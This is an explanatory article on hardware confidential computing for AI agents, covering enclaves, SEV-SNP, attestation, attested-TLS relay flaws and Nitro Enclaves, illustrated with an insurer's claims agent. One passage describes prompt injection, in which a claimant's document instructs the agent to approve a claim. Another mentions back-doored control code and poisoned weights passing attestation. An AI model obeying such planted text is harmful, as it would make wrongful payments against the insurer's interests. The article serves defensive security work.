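# Confidential computing for AI agents: enclaves, attestation and model hash pinning

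## What does a trusted execution environment protect, and from whom?

Confidential computing uses hardware to protect data while a computer is processing it. Its typical users are cloud customers, who run software on other people's machines and want to prevent the owners from reading or altering the data it handles. Chip makers built these techniques for ordinary server software. AI agents are a newer and more awkward use because an agent collects private data and also holds the keys to act on it.

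An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human intervention between steps. The model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers, and the software that computes replies from them. Control code, an ordinary program, passes text to the model and carries out the actions specified in the replies. The agent also has memory (the text it is working on and any records it keeps between tasks), credentials such as passwords and cryptographic keys, and tools, which are the outside services and programs it can call.

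Suppose an insurer uses an agent to settle claims. The insurer rents its machines from a cloud provider, and a software firm wrote the control code. The insurer runs its own copy of an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights. When a claim comes in, the agent reads the claimant's medical files, compares them with the policy and, if the claim is valid, orders a payment using a credential for the payment system. The obvious risks are that somebody might read the medical files, steal the credential, or change a decision before it becomes a payment.

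### Data in use

Data can be at rest on a disk, in transit across a network, or in use, which means it is in a computer's memory and processor while a program works on it. Encrypting data at rest and in transit is routine, and the insurer does both. Neither protects data in use, because the agent has to decrypt a medical file before the model can read it. The file is then in memory as plain text, and so is the payment credential.

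On a rented machine, someone else controls the memory. A cloud provider runs many customers' virtual machines on one physical computer, and a program called the hypervisor divides the hardware among them. In conventional virtualisation the hypervisor can read and write everything in a virtual machine's memory and registers, as Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer from the vendor Confidential.ai. Providers respond with background checks, access audits and segmented networks, but these don't remove the hypervisor's access. *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, an article in Communications of the ACM, lists ways a customer's data can be exposed, often without the customer finding out: a bug in the provider's software, a malicious insider or a stray crash dump.

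Agents raise the stakes. Bursell (2026), in *Protecting Agentic AI Workloads with Confidential Computing*, points out that an agent usually acts by means of a private key, so whoever copies the key gains every power that the owner delegated to the agent. He adds that owning the data centre does not settle the matter, since a system administrator does not normally have the authority of the chief financial officer, and so should not have the authority of the chief financial officer's agent either. (Bursell runs the Confidential Computing Consortium, the industry body that promotes the technology, but the argument doesn't depend on that.)

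More software on the same machine can't close the gap. If the agent encrypts its own memory, the key has to be in memory too. Some cryptographic methods compute on data while it stays encrypted, but *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026), a survey of confidential computing for agents, reports that they are 100 to 10,000 times slower. That is too slow for a large model that has to answer while someone waits.

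### What the hardware provides

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host's operator and operating system are not meant to read or alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) requires a TEE to provide some level of assurance that outsiders cannot view the data in use, change the data, or change the code.

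Every TEE still requires some trust. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. For an agent on an ordinary cloud machine, it includes the hypervisor, the provider's management software and the people who can log in to either. For an agent in a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, it shrinks to AMD's chip and firmware plus whatever the customer put in the virtual machine. Asad and colleagues fairly describe this as trading trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one.

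A hash is a short, fixed-length value computed from data. Changing any bit of the data changes the hash. SEV-SNP uses SHA-384, which produces 384 bits, or 96 hexadecimal characters, whether the input is a one-line script or a model file of many gigabytes. A measurement is a hash of code or data recorded when it is loaded into a TEE. For an SEV-SNP virtual machine, the launch measurement covers the initial code and data, typically just the firmware that starts the machine. Files that the machine opens later, including model weights, are not covered unless something extends the chain of measurements to them.

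It helps to keep three kinds of protection apart, because products often supply one without another:

- Confidentiality means that nobody outside reads the medical file.
- Integrity means that nobody outside changes the file, the code or the amount to be paid.
- Proof of identity means that a distant party can check which software is running, and on what hardware, before sending anything to it. The process is called remote attestation.

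Homomorphic encryption, a method for computing on encrypted data, keeps the data confidential, but by itself it can't ensure that the other side performed the right operations. A trusted platform module, a small security chip found in many computers, can attest to the software that a machine started, but it protects only keys, not other data. The Consortium's list of TEE properties treats the ability to attest as optional, but its definition of confidential computing requires an attested TEE. The stricter definition is the useful one for the insurer, because without attestation it would have to take the provider's word that the TEE is isolated.

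### Where the boundary runs

TEEs differ mostly in how much they enclose. The table gives the main types as vendors' documentation described them in December 2026.

| Boundary | Examples | What lies inside | What to know for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process enclave | Intel SGX | One application, or a part of one | Smallest trusted computing base; limited protected memory; does not reach the GPU |
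| Enclave virtual machine | AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine carved out of a larger one | No disk, no external network, no login; AWS's hypervisor enforces the isolation |
| Confidential virtual machine | AMD SEV, AMD SEV-SNP, Intel TDX | A whole virtual machine with its operating system | Runs existing software; everything in the machine, administrators included, is on the trusted side |
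| Confidential GPU | NVIDIA Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin | GPU memory and the computation on it | Works only together with a confidential virtual machine |

A small boundary leaves less code that could contain a flaw, but requires more work from the developer. Intel describes SGX as needing a specialised programming model, whereas TDX works with a standard operating system and virtual machine. Forough and colleagues conclude that SGX suits especially sensitive pieces, such as the code that handles credentials, but is cumbersome for running a complete agent. TDX and SEV-SNP fit the way companies already deploy agents, though they have a larger trusted computing base with little isolation inside it.

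The GPU row exists because large models run on GPUs. If only the CPU is confidential, the weights, every prompt and the model's cached state for the conversation leave the protected area as soon as the GPU starts work. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, both weights and prompts are encrypted and protected during execution.

### What SEV-SNP adds to plain SEV

AMD's similarly named products differ greatly in what they protect. SEV, which AMD introduced in 2016, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, so a hypervisor that reads the memory gets only ciphertext. But the hypervisor could still read the virtual machine's registers whenever control passed back to it. SEV-ES fixed this in 2017 by encrypting the registers too.

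Both versions left the hypervisor able to write to memory it couldn't read, which is enough to do harm. Suppose the claims agent keeps a list of paid claims in memory. The hypervisor copies the encrypted page that holds the list, lets the agent pay a claim, then puts the old copy back. The key and the address haven't changed, so the page decrypts correctly, but the payment is missing from the list and the agent may well pay the claim again.

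AMD's white paper introducing SEV-SNP (2020) calls this replay and groups it with three other attacks on integrity. The hypervisor can overwrite memory with junk. It can make two of the virtual machine's pages share one physical page, so that writing to one corrupts the other. It can also secretly change which physical page an address maps to. AMD concedes that none of these attacks compromises a virtual machine by itself, because the software inside has to act on the wrong data and its behavior is hard to predict. The attacks are still a concern when that software is an agent with a payment credential.

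SEV-SNP uses a reverse map table, which has one entry for every 4-kilobyte page of physical memory. Each entry records the page's owner and the address where the page belongs in the owner's virtual machine. The processor checks the entry on every write to a protected page, and whenever the virtual machine reads one of its own pages. If the hypervisor tries to restore an old copy of the payments list, the write fails immediately because the hypervisor doesn't own the page.

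Catching a switched page takes one more step. The hypervisor legitimately assigns memory to virtual machines, so it could replace a page by assigning a fresh one to the same address. But the hardware marks every newly assigned page as unvalidated, and only the virtual machine can validate it. When the agent's machine next reads that address, the processor raises an exception. Since the machine had already validated a page there, the page must have been switched without its knowledge, and the machine should stop. Together, the two mechanisms guarantee that a read of private memory either returns the value last written there or fails visibly.

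AMD distinguishes the versions of SEV by the attacker each assumes. SEV and SEV-ES assume a hypervisor that is "benign but vulnerable", meaning it has bugs but isn't malicious. SEV-SNP assumes a malicious hypervisor that may coordinate attacks with other components. An insurer worried about bugs in its provider's software gets some protection from plain SEV, but it needs SEV-SNP or TDX if it doesn't want to have to trust the provider.

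SEV and SEV-SNP machines also prove their identity differently. On Google Cloud, an SEV machine attests at boot through a virtual security chip that Google supplies, while an SEV-SNP machine can request a report directly from AMD's security processor at any time. Customers can easily end up with plain SEV, the weaker version. As of December 2026, Google Cloud's *Encrypt workload data in-use with Confidential GKE Nodes* still says that a new cluster gets plain SEV if the customer sets only the general flag for confidential nodes. Speed is not much of a reason to choose SEV over SEV-SNP. The Communications of the ACM article reports a performance loss of about 4% on a standard processor benchmark and 2% on server-side Java, on the first generation of chips with SEV-SNP.

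### Who is kept out

At least six parties could do the claims agent harm, and a TEE is a good defence against only some of them.

Forough and colleagues sort attackers into four classes and say that confidential computing is primarily designed to defeat one of them, the malicious infrastructure operator. This class includes the cloud provider's staff, its management software, and any intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. With SEV-SNP or TDX, these attackers should be unable to read the medical files or the credential in memory, or to alter them undetected. They can still shut the agent down or deprive it of resources, because no current TEE guarantees availability. They can also see when the agent runs and how much traffic it sends, which may be enough to infer that a claim led to a payment.

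Protection against physical attacks is less clear. The Consortium counts basic ones, such as monitoring the memory bus, as within the scope of confidential computing, while AMD's white paper excludes attacks that manipulate the memory bus of a running machine. In practice, the product's own threat model determines which attacks are covered. As Asad and colleagues explain, the strange consequence is that the customer distrusts the cloud company as operator of the hypervisor but trusts the same company as keeper of the hardware.

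AWS's *Confidential computing* distinguishes two kinds of protection, one from the cloud operator and one between the more and less trusted parts of a customer's own system. AWS says every instance on its Nitro hardware already has the first kind, because its staff have no way to log in to the host or read an instance's memory. The company has put this commitment into its service terms, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed the design claims. A Nitro Enclave has, in AWS's words, "the same level of protection from the cloud operator" as a normal instance, so an insurer that distrusts AWS gains no extra isolation from it by moving its agent into an enclave. AWS's hypervisor and hardware remain in the trusted computing base, and the evidence that they behave as described comes from AWS, its contract and NCC Group's review.

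The enclave does add protection from the customer's own administrators. According to AWS's *What is Nitro Enclaves?*, even the root user of its parent machine cannot access the enclave. A confidential virtual machine does not provide this protection by default. Intel's diagram of TDX includes the virtual machine's administrator among the elements that can access the confidential data, while SGX excludes that administrator. An employee of the insurer with root access inside a TDX machine can therefore open the medical files even when the hardware works as intended. Researchers are trying to combine the two designs. *EnclaveX* (2026) places process-level TEEs inside confidential virtual machines and extends them to the GPU, to keep out even an administrator with root privileges over the cluster.

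The hypervisor already separates tenants that share a physical machine. A TEE gives the insurer a second layer of protection in case another tenant breaks through that separation and takes over the hypervisor. It is a weaker defence against a tenant who infers information from shared caches or timing without taking over the hypervisor. Chip makers have reduced these leaks, called side channels, but have not eliminated them.

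A TEE gives the insurer only indirect protection from the agent's developer, because the developer's code runs inside it. If the software firm hid a back door in the control code, the TEE will run the back door, shield it from inspection by the host and report a valid measurement. Asad and colleagues describe the measurement as "identity, not behavior". If the insurer has had a particular build audited, however, a measurement can show that this build is the one running.

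A TEE also offers little protection from the model provider, because weights poisoned during training pass attestation just as clean ones do. The claims agent uses an open-weight model on the insurer's own machines, so the provider never receives the medical files. If the provider served the model from its own computers, it would receive them, and the insurer's TEE could not protect them there. A company with secret weights may want a TEE to keep its customers and their cloud from copying the model. Published weights don't need to be kept secret, but users still need to know they have the right file.

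The remaining attacker is the author of a malicious document. A claimant, or a forger of hospital letters, could submit a file containing text that instructs the agent to approve the claim. This is prompt injection, and Forough and colleagues state clearly that a TEE does not prevent it. The document arrives as ordinary input, and the unmodified code passes it to the unmodified model. If the model follows the instruction, the agent sends the payment order while all the hardware's guarantees still hold.

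### Which parts of the claims agent fit inside

| Part of the claims agent | Can it lie inside a TEE? |
|---|---|
| Control code | Yes |
| Model weights and the model's working state | Yes, but a large model also needs a confidential GPU |
| Medical files while the agent reads them | Yes |
| Stored files and long-term records | Only while in use; on disk they depend on encryption, with the key kept inside |
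| Payment credential | Yes |
| Payment system | No, it is a separate system that receives the order in readable form |
| Hospitals, claimants and the documents they send | No |
| The claims handler's own computer | No |

A TEE makes the agent's payment credential hard to steal, which protects against the thief Bursell describes. But the agent can still use the credential, and a deceived agent will use it for the wrong payment. Preventing that requires limits in the payment system and checks in the control code, such as a maximum sum or a second approval. If the control code includes such checks, a TEE can keep the cloud operator from removing them.

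## How does remote attestation show what is running?

If the insurer puts the payment credential into the claims agent's startup image, anyone at the cloud provider who can copy the image can also copy the credential. It is safer to start the agent without secrets, check from a distance that the right software is running on a genuine chip, and only then send the credential. This check is called remote attestation, and giving a workload a decryption key or credential only after it passes the check is called key release.

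### From an image to a key

Suppose the agent runs in a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP, and the insurer keeps the credential on a key server in its own office. The procedure then goes like this:

1. The insurer's engineers build an image, a file that contains the operating system, the control code and their settings.
2. They work out which measurements the image should produce and record them as reference values. A reference value is the measurement that a verifier expects from approved software.
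3. The cloud provider starts the virtual machine. Before the first instruction runs, AMD's security processor, a separate core on the chip, hashes the machine's initial memory.
4. The key server picks a nonce, a long random number that it has never used before, and sends it to the machine.
5. Software in the machine passes the nonce to the security processor. The processor puts it in a report with the launch measurement and the firmware version, and signs the report.
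6. The key server checks the signature, then the certificates that link the signing key to AMD.
7. It compares the nonce, the firmware version, the machine's settings and the measurements with its policy, which lists what the insurer accepts.
8. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the credential so that only this machine can decrypt it, and sends it.

Each check catches a different problem. Without the signature check, a program on an ordinary computer could send the expected measurement. A genuine chip with old firmware also produces a valid signature, but the firmware may have a flaw that AMD has since fixed. The settings matter because SEV-SNP has a debugging mode in which the hypervisor can read a protected machine's memory, and a machine in that mode can still have the right launch measurement.

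*TLS and TEEs* (Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina) describes a working version from Cocos AI, a platform on which several parties compute on confidential data together. The user's command-line tool generates a random 64-byte nonce. AMD's root key certifies an intermediate key, which certifies the individual chip's key. A policy file on the user's side contains, among other things, the launch measurement, the lowest acceptable firmware version and the chip's identity.

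Companies usually hand out secrets without attestation. In a cluster run by Kubernetes, the standard software for running programs across many machines, a program presents an account identity to a secrets broker. The broker trusts the cluster's control plane to have assigned that identity correctly, as Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains. Whoever runs the control plane can therefore obtain the secret. With attestation, the broker relies on the chip's signature instead. AWS's key management service can require attestation from Nitro Enclaves. A machine with a confidential GPU must also produce evidence for the GPU.

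### How one register covers many components

An SEV-SNP launch measurement typically stops at the firmware, so for the evidence to cover the operating system and the control code, each stage has to measure the next before starting it. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues give a simple example in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (RFC 9334), an attestation framework from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet. In their example, a device's read-only startup code measures the bootloader, which then measures the kernel, the core of the operating system. The bootloader must not be able to alter its own measurement, or a malicious bootloader could replace it with a false one.

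The measurements go into a platform configuration register (PCR), a slot that software can extend but not freely overwrite. The rule for extending it is

new = H(old || measurement)

where H is the hash function and || means writing one value directly after the other.

As a toy example, let every measurement be a two-digit number, and let H(x) be the remainder when x is divided by 97. The register starts at 00. The control code has the measurement 41, and the model loader, the program that opens the weights, has 23. The first step gives H(0041) = 41 and the second gives H(4123) = 49, so the insurer records 49 as its reference value.

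| What the machine loads | Register after the first component | Register after the second |
|---|---|---|
| Control code (41), then model loader (23) | 41 | 49 |
| Same components in the opposite order | 23 | 13 |
| Altered control code (42), then model loader (23) | 42 | 52 |

The toy hash is too weak for real use because an attacker can easily find a number that brings the register to the approved value. Suppose an attacker substitutes control code whose measurement is 77, which leaves the register at 77. Once running, this code can't reset the register, but it can extend it with any number. Extending it with 12 gives H(7712) = 49, the approved value. Real hash functions such as SHA-384 are designed to make finding such a number infeasible.

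The final value doesn't show which component changed, so the machine also keeps a log of the individual measurements. The verifier recomputes the register from the log and compares the result with the signed value. The log needs no separate protection, because any edit to it would make the two values differ.

### Attester, verifier and relying party

In the steps above, the insurer's key server both checked the evidence and acted on the result. Larger systems split these jobs, and the usual names for the roles come from RFC 9334. The attester is the machine that produces evidence about itself, here the agent's virtual machine. The verifier is the party or service that checks the evidence against expected values and issues an attestation result. The relying party uses that result to decide whether to hand something over.

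The verifier needs help from two more parties. An endorser, usually the chip's manufacturer, vouches that the hardware can measure and sign properly. A reference value provider, usually whoever built the software, supplies the expected measurements. Appraising evidence is specialised work. It is unrealistic to expect every relying party to do it, according to the abstract of a draft format for reference values in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*.

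The verifier and the relying party each apply their own policy. A verifier might report that the machine is genuine SEV-SNP hardware running build 41 of the claims agent. The insurer's document store could accept that, while the payment system requires build 42 because build 41 had a bug in its payment limits.

Evidence can reach the relying party by two routes. In the passport model, the agent's machine sends its evidence to the verifier, receives a signed result and presents it to relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport. The payment system and the document store can accept the same result, and neither has to parse AMD's report format. But a result that the payment system receives at noon may come from a check made at nine that morning.

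In the background-check model, the machine gives its evidence to the payment system, which forwards it to the verifier and gets the result back, much as an employer calls a job applicant's former employer. The payment system can demand new evidence for each request, but the verifier has to be reachable every time. The evidence also passes through every relying party, and it can reveal a lot about a machine and its software. Cocos AI uses a variant in which the user's tool is both relying party and verifier, so no outside service is involved.

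The background-check model is better for a credential that can move money. The passport model makes more sense when many services need the same attestation result and an old one can do little harm.

### When the cloud provider is the verifier

A cloud provider can offer to be the verifier, which spares the customer a lot of work. The insurer then receives a result signed by the provider instead of a report signed by AMD's chip. It has to trust the provider to check the report honestly, even though it was trying to avoid trusting the provider. A dishonest provider, or an intruder who had stolen its signing key, could issue a passing result for an unprotected machine.

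Such a result isn't evidence against the provider, but it can still expose an employee of the insurer who started the wrong build, or an outsider who swapped the image but has no access to the provider's verification service.

The provider can also enter the chain lower down, through virtual security chips like the ones Google supplies for plain SEV machines and Microsoft supplies on Azure. In *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing*, Sardar (2025) asks who owns the seed of the endorsement key for Azure's virtual chip, and who signs that key. Any customer who relies on a virtual chip needs to know, because whoever controls the key can sign false measurements.

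The insurer can run its own verifier instead of relying on the provider's. Open-source options include Trustee and Veraison, both cited in *TrustMee* (2026), a paper on making attestation evidence easier to verify. The insurer can also use a separate company as the verifier. In June, Lugani and Narjala (2026) announced in *Verifiable, private AI* that Intel Trust Authority was generally available as an independent verifier for Confidential Space, Google's environment for analysing data from several parties. On a machine with an Intel TDX chip, this adds no new company to the trusted computing base, since the customer already depends on Intel, but it means Intel verifies its own hardware.

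Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a relying party can also ask the verifier to attest to its own software first. Somebody has to check that evidence too, so the insurer can't delegate everything.

### Fresh evidence

The signature on an attestation report stays valid for years, so an attacker who recorded a report from the claims agent in March could present it in December, when the machine is running something else. *PRA-TLS* (2026), a paper on attesting the client side of a connection, treats this replay attack as one of its main threats and requires the verifier to accept only evidence produced in response to the current request.

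The nonce shows that a report is new. The key server has only just picked it, and nobody could have predicted it, so a report that contains it must be newer than the request. Timestamps would be simpler, but in many TEEs the only clock is outside the protected area, where the host could change it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a third method, in which a central service regularly sends a new identifier to everyone and a report has to include the latest one. The verifier then doesn't have to remember a separate nonce for every machine, but a report remains acceptable until the identifier changes.

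A nonce dates only the signature. The measurements beneath it may be as old as the machine's last start.

### Why the evidence has to belong to the connection

Fresh evidence can still come from the wrong machine in a relay attack. Suppose an attacker sets up a server that poses as the claims agent, and the insurer's key server connects to it and sends a nonce. The attacker forwards the nonce to the real agent, collects a genuine report and passes it back. Because the signature, the nonce and the measurements are all correct, the key server hands the payment credential to the attacker.

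The defence is to tie the report to the connection as well as to the machine. Most internet connections use TLS, the protocol that secures web pages. TLS begins with a handshake, in which the two sides agree on secret keys and the server proves its identity with a certificate. Attested TLS adds attestation evidence to this handshake.

An SEV-SNP report has a field that software inside the machine can fill with data, and the chip's signature covers that field. In the Cocos AI design, the agent's machine creates a new key pair for every connection and fills the field with a hash of the public key and the nonce. The attacker can still forward the report, but can't complete the handshake without the matching private key, which is in the real agent's protected memory.

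Google's open-source Prompt Encryption SDK, released in June 2026, is an example of such an attested channel. One half goes into the customer's application and the other into the server that runs the model inside a TEE. They set up an attested TLS session, in which the application checks that the server is running an authorised workload in a confidential environment. The application then sends prompts and receives replies through this session. Ordinary TLS often ends at a cloud provider's load balancer, a machine that distributes requests among servers, and the prompt is readable from there on. With the SDK, encryption continues into the TEE. Lugani and Narjala don't specify when in the handshake the server produces its evidence or what ties it to the session. A customer should check this in the published code, because many designs have flaws here.

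### The relay weakness in attested TLS

Two studies in 2026 found different flaws in attested TLS, and both involved Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden. The first flaw concerns the server's identity, which ordinary TLS establishes with a certificate. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examined two protocols, one of them from Intel, that send attestation evidence in place of the usual certificate. The client learns that the right software is running on a genuine chip, but not whose machine it is. An attacker can therefore divert the connection to another machine that runs the same software. This is dangerous only if the other machine is compromised, for example because the attacker has physical access to it and can tamper with its hardware.

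The second study, by Sardar, Viacheslav Dubeyko and Jean-Marie Jacquet for the ESORICS 2026 conference, is about relay attacks. The researchers modelled attested TLS in ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical description of a protocol for attacks. They tried seven ways of tying evidence to the connection, using nonces, the server's public key, a value derived early in the handshake, and combinations of these. The IETF draft *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven were insecure.

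The cause is mostly timing. In a TLS handshake, the two sides first compute a shared secret, then derive keys that encrypt the rest of the handshake, and finally derive the keys that encrypt the data. The seven designs all produce their evidence during the handshake, before the final keys exist, so it can't refer to the keys that will protect the payment credential. Sardar (2026), in *Formal Analysis of Attested TLS*, concludes that evidence made during the handshake can be tied at most to the keys that encrypt the handshake. Miladinovic and colleagues concede that existing products, including their own, didn't tie the evidence even to the shared secret.

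An attacker can simply forward a report that contains only a nonce, as in the example of the fake claims agent. If the report contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the private key. Miladinovic and colleagues argue that an attacker must therefore break the TEE's isolation first. Sardar and colleagues answer that keys can leak in other ways, because software may load the key from outside the TEE or generate one that an attacker can guess. They cite a flaw in some AMD Zen 5 processors that could make them return poor random numbers while signalling success, though they don't claim that it broke any particular attested TLS product.

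The attack is hard because Cocos AI makes a new key for every connection. Unless the key was predictable, a thief would have to extract it while the client is still waiting for the handshake to finish. The flaw's entry in the public vulnerability database, reproduced in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), rates the attack's complexity as high and assumes an attacker with local access, but still gives the flaw a severity of 7.5 out of 10. The researchers also have a point, because attestation should add a second line of defence in case a key leaks, and here it doesn't.

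Their main remedy is to attest after the handshake. Once the connection is set up, the server produces evidence that includes a value derived from the session's final keys, and the client withholds its secrets until it has checked that evidence. A report relayed from another session would contain the wrong value. Sardar listed no known attacks on this approach in April 2026, which is encouraging but weaker than a proof. The approach requires care from application developers, because the encrypted connection is open before the client has checked what is running on the server.

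*Beyond the Identity Crisis*, by Oina and Miladinovic, reports that Cocos AI acknowledged the flaw and rebuilt its protocol to tie the evidence to the handshake keys. On August 16, 2026, Cocos AI published two more advisories, both rated critical. One described code that could accept an SEV-SNP report with an empty binding field, so even a sound protocol design would have given little protection. On September 4, Privasys, a smaller vendor, switched to performing attestation after the handshake. Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July about relay attacks on its product Contrast, but Sardar and colleagues still counted Contrast and Meta's AI system as vulnerable in September. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) identifies the Meta system as Private Processing, which serves WhatsApp. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed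 that system without finding the problem.

Anjuna, which sells confidential computing software, defended the hardware and blamed the protocol for the attested TLS flaw. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real* (Van Lare, 2026) recommends attesting each enclave first, giving a shared secret only to those that pass, and building the private connection from that secret. A month later, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on the hardware in *DDRop* by forging attestation reports on Intel TDX with a small device on the memory bus.

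Van Lare's method helps, but it doesn't rule out diversion as completely as he suggests. The secret has to reach the enclave, so the evidence must include a key for encrypting it, and that key must not leak either. A machine in the attacker's basement with a genuine chip and identical software would pass attestation and receive the secret.

The insurer therefore also needs to check whose machine it is. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes evidence that a machine belongs to a named organisation, on the assumption that a reputable organisation will keep attackers away from its hardware. Birkholz and colleagues similarly note that a company may want to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer. The insurer could list the identities of approved chips in its policy, but for a rented machine it would probably have to get that list from the cloud provider.

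### From a hash to source code

Even if every check passes and the connection is sound, the measurement identifies the code but doesn't show what it does. Forough and colleagues observe that evidence is useful only to the extent that the relying party can interpret the code identity in it, and the insurer can't interpret a value it simply took from the software firm.

A reproducible build closes most of this gap. Anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets the same image, bit for bit. An auditor can read the source, build the image and compare its measurement with the attested one. Ordinary builds produce different images for trivial reasons. A compiler may write the date into its output, an archive program may store files in whatever order the disk returns them, and the build may download the newest version of a library. Engineers have to eliminate each source of variation.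 Even then, matching images don't rule out a corrupted compiler, because everyone who uses it will get the same corrupted image.

A signed build record requires less work from the auditor. The service that compiles the software signs a statement giving the image's hash, the version of the source it was built from and the build instructions. The insurer must trust the build service, but if an engineer at the software firm substitutes a different image after the build, its hash won't match the record. A firm that won't publish its source can also use this method, provided it lets an auditor read the version named in the record.

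Neither method prevents the firm from preparing a special build for one customer and giving that customer a reference value to match. A public transparency log makes this hard to hide. The log's operator can add entries but can't remove any without being noticed, and the insurer's verifier rejects any measurement that isn't in the log. To target the insurer, the firm would have to publish the special build's hash where anyone could find it.

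Most such logs use a tree of hashes. The operator hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one top hash covers the whole log. In a log of about a million entries, proving that a particular entry is included takes only 20 hashes. Changing an old entry changes the top hash. The operator could still show different logs to different people, so outside observers need to compare the top hashes they receive. An honestly run log makes bad builds discoverable, but someone still has to look for them.

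The insurer also has to keep the list of accepted measurements current, because every security patch produces a new image with a new hash. If it forgets to remove the old hash, an attacker can start the old image, with its known vulnerabilities, and pass attestation. The policy also has to cover every part of the image. Sardar and colleagues report that on August 24, 2026, Edgeless Systems disclosed a critical flaw in Contrast, which generated policies that failed to detect some image substitutions.

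Customers often depend on others for these values. If the cloud provider supplies the firmware that starts a virtual machine, the insurer needs either the provider's reference value for it or the source code to rebuild it. The practitioner behind the blog Unmitigated Risk, who believes in confidential computing, argues that attestation infrastructure does not work at scale. A company that builds one image for one agent can manage the list by hand, but this gets much harder with hundreds of images on several clouds.

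### What happens after launch

A measurement records a component at the moment the machine loads it. If an attacker exploits a bug in the control code an hour later and takes over the running program, the next report will still contain the approved values, because the attacker changed the program's memory, not the file it was loaded from.

Agents change more after launch than most server software does. The claims agent might download a new tool, save notes that affect how it handles the next claim, or write and run a short script to add up hospital bills. None of this appears in the evidence unless the control code extends a register before it uses each item. The model's weights must be recorded in the same way, and their hash needs a separate check.

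The insurer can ask for attestation again while the agent is working. Martinez recommends this technique on behalf of the Confidential Computing Consortium in *Agentic AI Security is moving fast. Here’s where to start*. A second report would show whether someone had restarted the machine from a different image, or whether the control code had recorded a new tool in a register. If nothing has extended the registers since the first report, the second contains the same measurements, however much the agent's behaviour has changed.

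Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a machine's state can change immediately after it produces evidence, and that a verifier can only shorten the period in which such a change goes undetected. This matters a great deal for key release because the insurer can't take back a credential that an agent has copied into its memory, though it can make the credential expire. If the payment system accepts each credential for ten minutes and the key server requires new evidence before issuing the next one, a machine that no longer passes attestation will be unable to pay within ten minutes.

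## How does an agent run in an AWS Nitro Enclave?

A Nitro Enclave is a virtual machine that takes its processor cores and memory from a larger one, its parent EC2 instance (a virtual machine rented from AWS, Amazon's cloud business). Enclaves are well suited to protecting a key and using it in a small program. An AI agent is harder to run in one because it usually needs a large model and many outside services, and an enclave has no GPU or network connection.

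### The enclave and its parent

The insurer first packages the claims agent as a container image, the standard format for shipping a program with its libraries. AWS's command-line tool converts this into an enclave image file, which also contains a Linux operating system, and prints the image's measurements. The insurer then runs another command on the parent to start the enclave with a chosen number of virtual CPUs and amount of memory.

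According to AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts*, the parent gives up those resources while the enclave runs. AWS's hypervisor blocks the parent from using or reading them. One parent can host up to four enclaves but must keep some capacity for itself. In an example from AWS's *Working with multiple enclaves*, four enclaves with four virtual CPUs each need an instance with at least 18, because the parent keeps two. AWS charges for the instance but not for the enclaves. It extended Nitro Enclaves to all its Regions in October 2025 (AWS, 2025), although its user guide still lists fewer.

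An enclave is based on Firecracker, AWS's software for microVMs, which are small, fast-starting virtual machines. A microVM separates customers from each other but does not by itself give them attestation. According to *‘nitro-enclave’ virtual machine (nitro-enclave)*, part of the documentation for the open-source emulator QEMU, an enclave adds a virtual device for talking to the parent and another, the Nitro Secure Module, for attestation.

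The enclave has no disk, so the agent's working data disappears when the enclave stops, and stopping the parent also stops the enclave. To keep its list of paid claims, the claims agent has to encrypt the list and hand it to the parent for storage. The parent can't read the list, but it can later return an old copy, as a hypervisor can with memory pages under plain SEV. The agent should therefore compare the list with the payment system's records before it pays anything.

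### How the agent reaches its tools

Data can enter or leave the enclave only through vsock, a local socket between the enclave and its parent. A vsock address consists of a machine number and a port number. The parent is always machine 3, and the first enclave is machine 16 by default, according to AWS's *Getting started*. Enclaves can't communicate with each other, even on the same parent.

Suppose the agent needs a scan report from a hospital:

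1. The control code inside the enclave connects over vsock to a proxy on the parent, a program that passes traffic on.
2. The proxy opens an ordinary network connection to the hospital's server.
3. The control code carries out a TLS handshake with the hospital through the proxy, and checks the hospital's certificate itself.
4. The request and the report cross the parent as ciphertext.

With this arrangement, anyone with root access on the parent can monitor the proxy to see which hospital the agent contacted, when, and roughly how much data it exchanged. If the developer lets the proxy handle TLS, anyone with that access can also read the medical file and change it before it reaches the agent.

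A proxy that can't read the traffic can still delay or drop it. If it drops the payment system's confirmation of a payment, the agent may conclude that the order failed and send it again, so the payment system should refuse to pay the same claim twice. The proxy could also hold back a message telling the agent to stop paying a suspicious clinic. A proxy with a short list of permitted addresses does limit where a deceived agent can send medical files, but the parent's administrator controls that list.

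An existing program needs some rebuilding to work this way. In a talk machine-transcribed in Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS staff ran a language model in an enclave. They needed proxies for the key service, the storage that held the model, and the connection to the chat interface.

### What the enclave's registers measure

AWS's hypervisor measures the image when it starts the enclave. AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists six registers, some of which describe the enclave's surroundings rather than its code. One depends on the parent's IAM role, an AWS identity whose permissions a machine can use.

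| Register | What it measures | When the insurer knows the value | What changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCR0 | The contents of the enclave image file | When it builds the image | Any change to those contents |
| PCR1 | The Linux kernel and the files it needs to start | When it builds the image | A new kernel |
| PCR2 | The application | When it builds the image | New control code or a new library |
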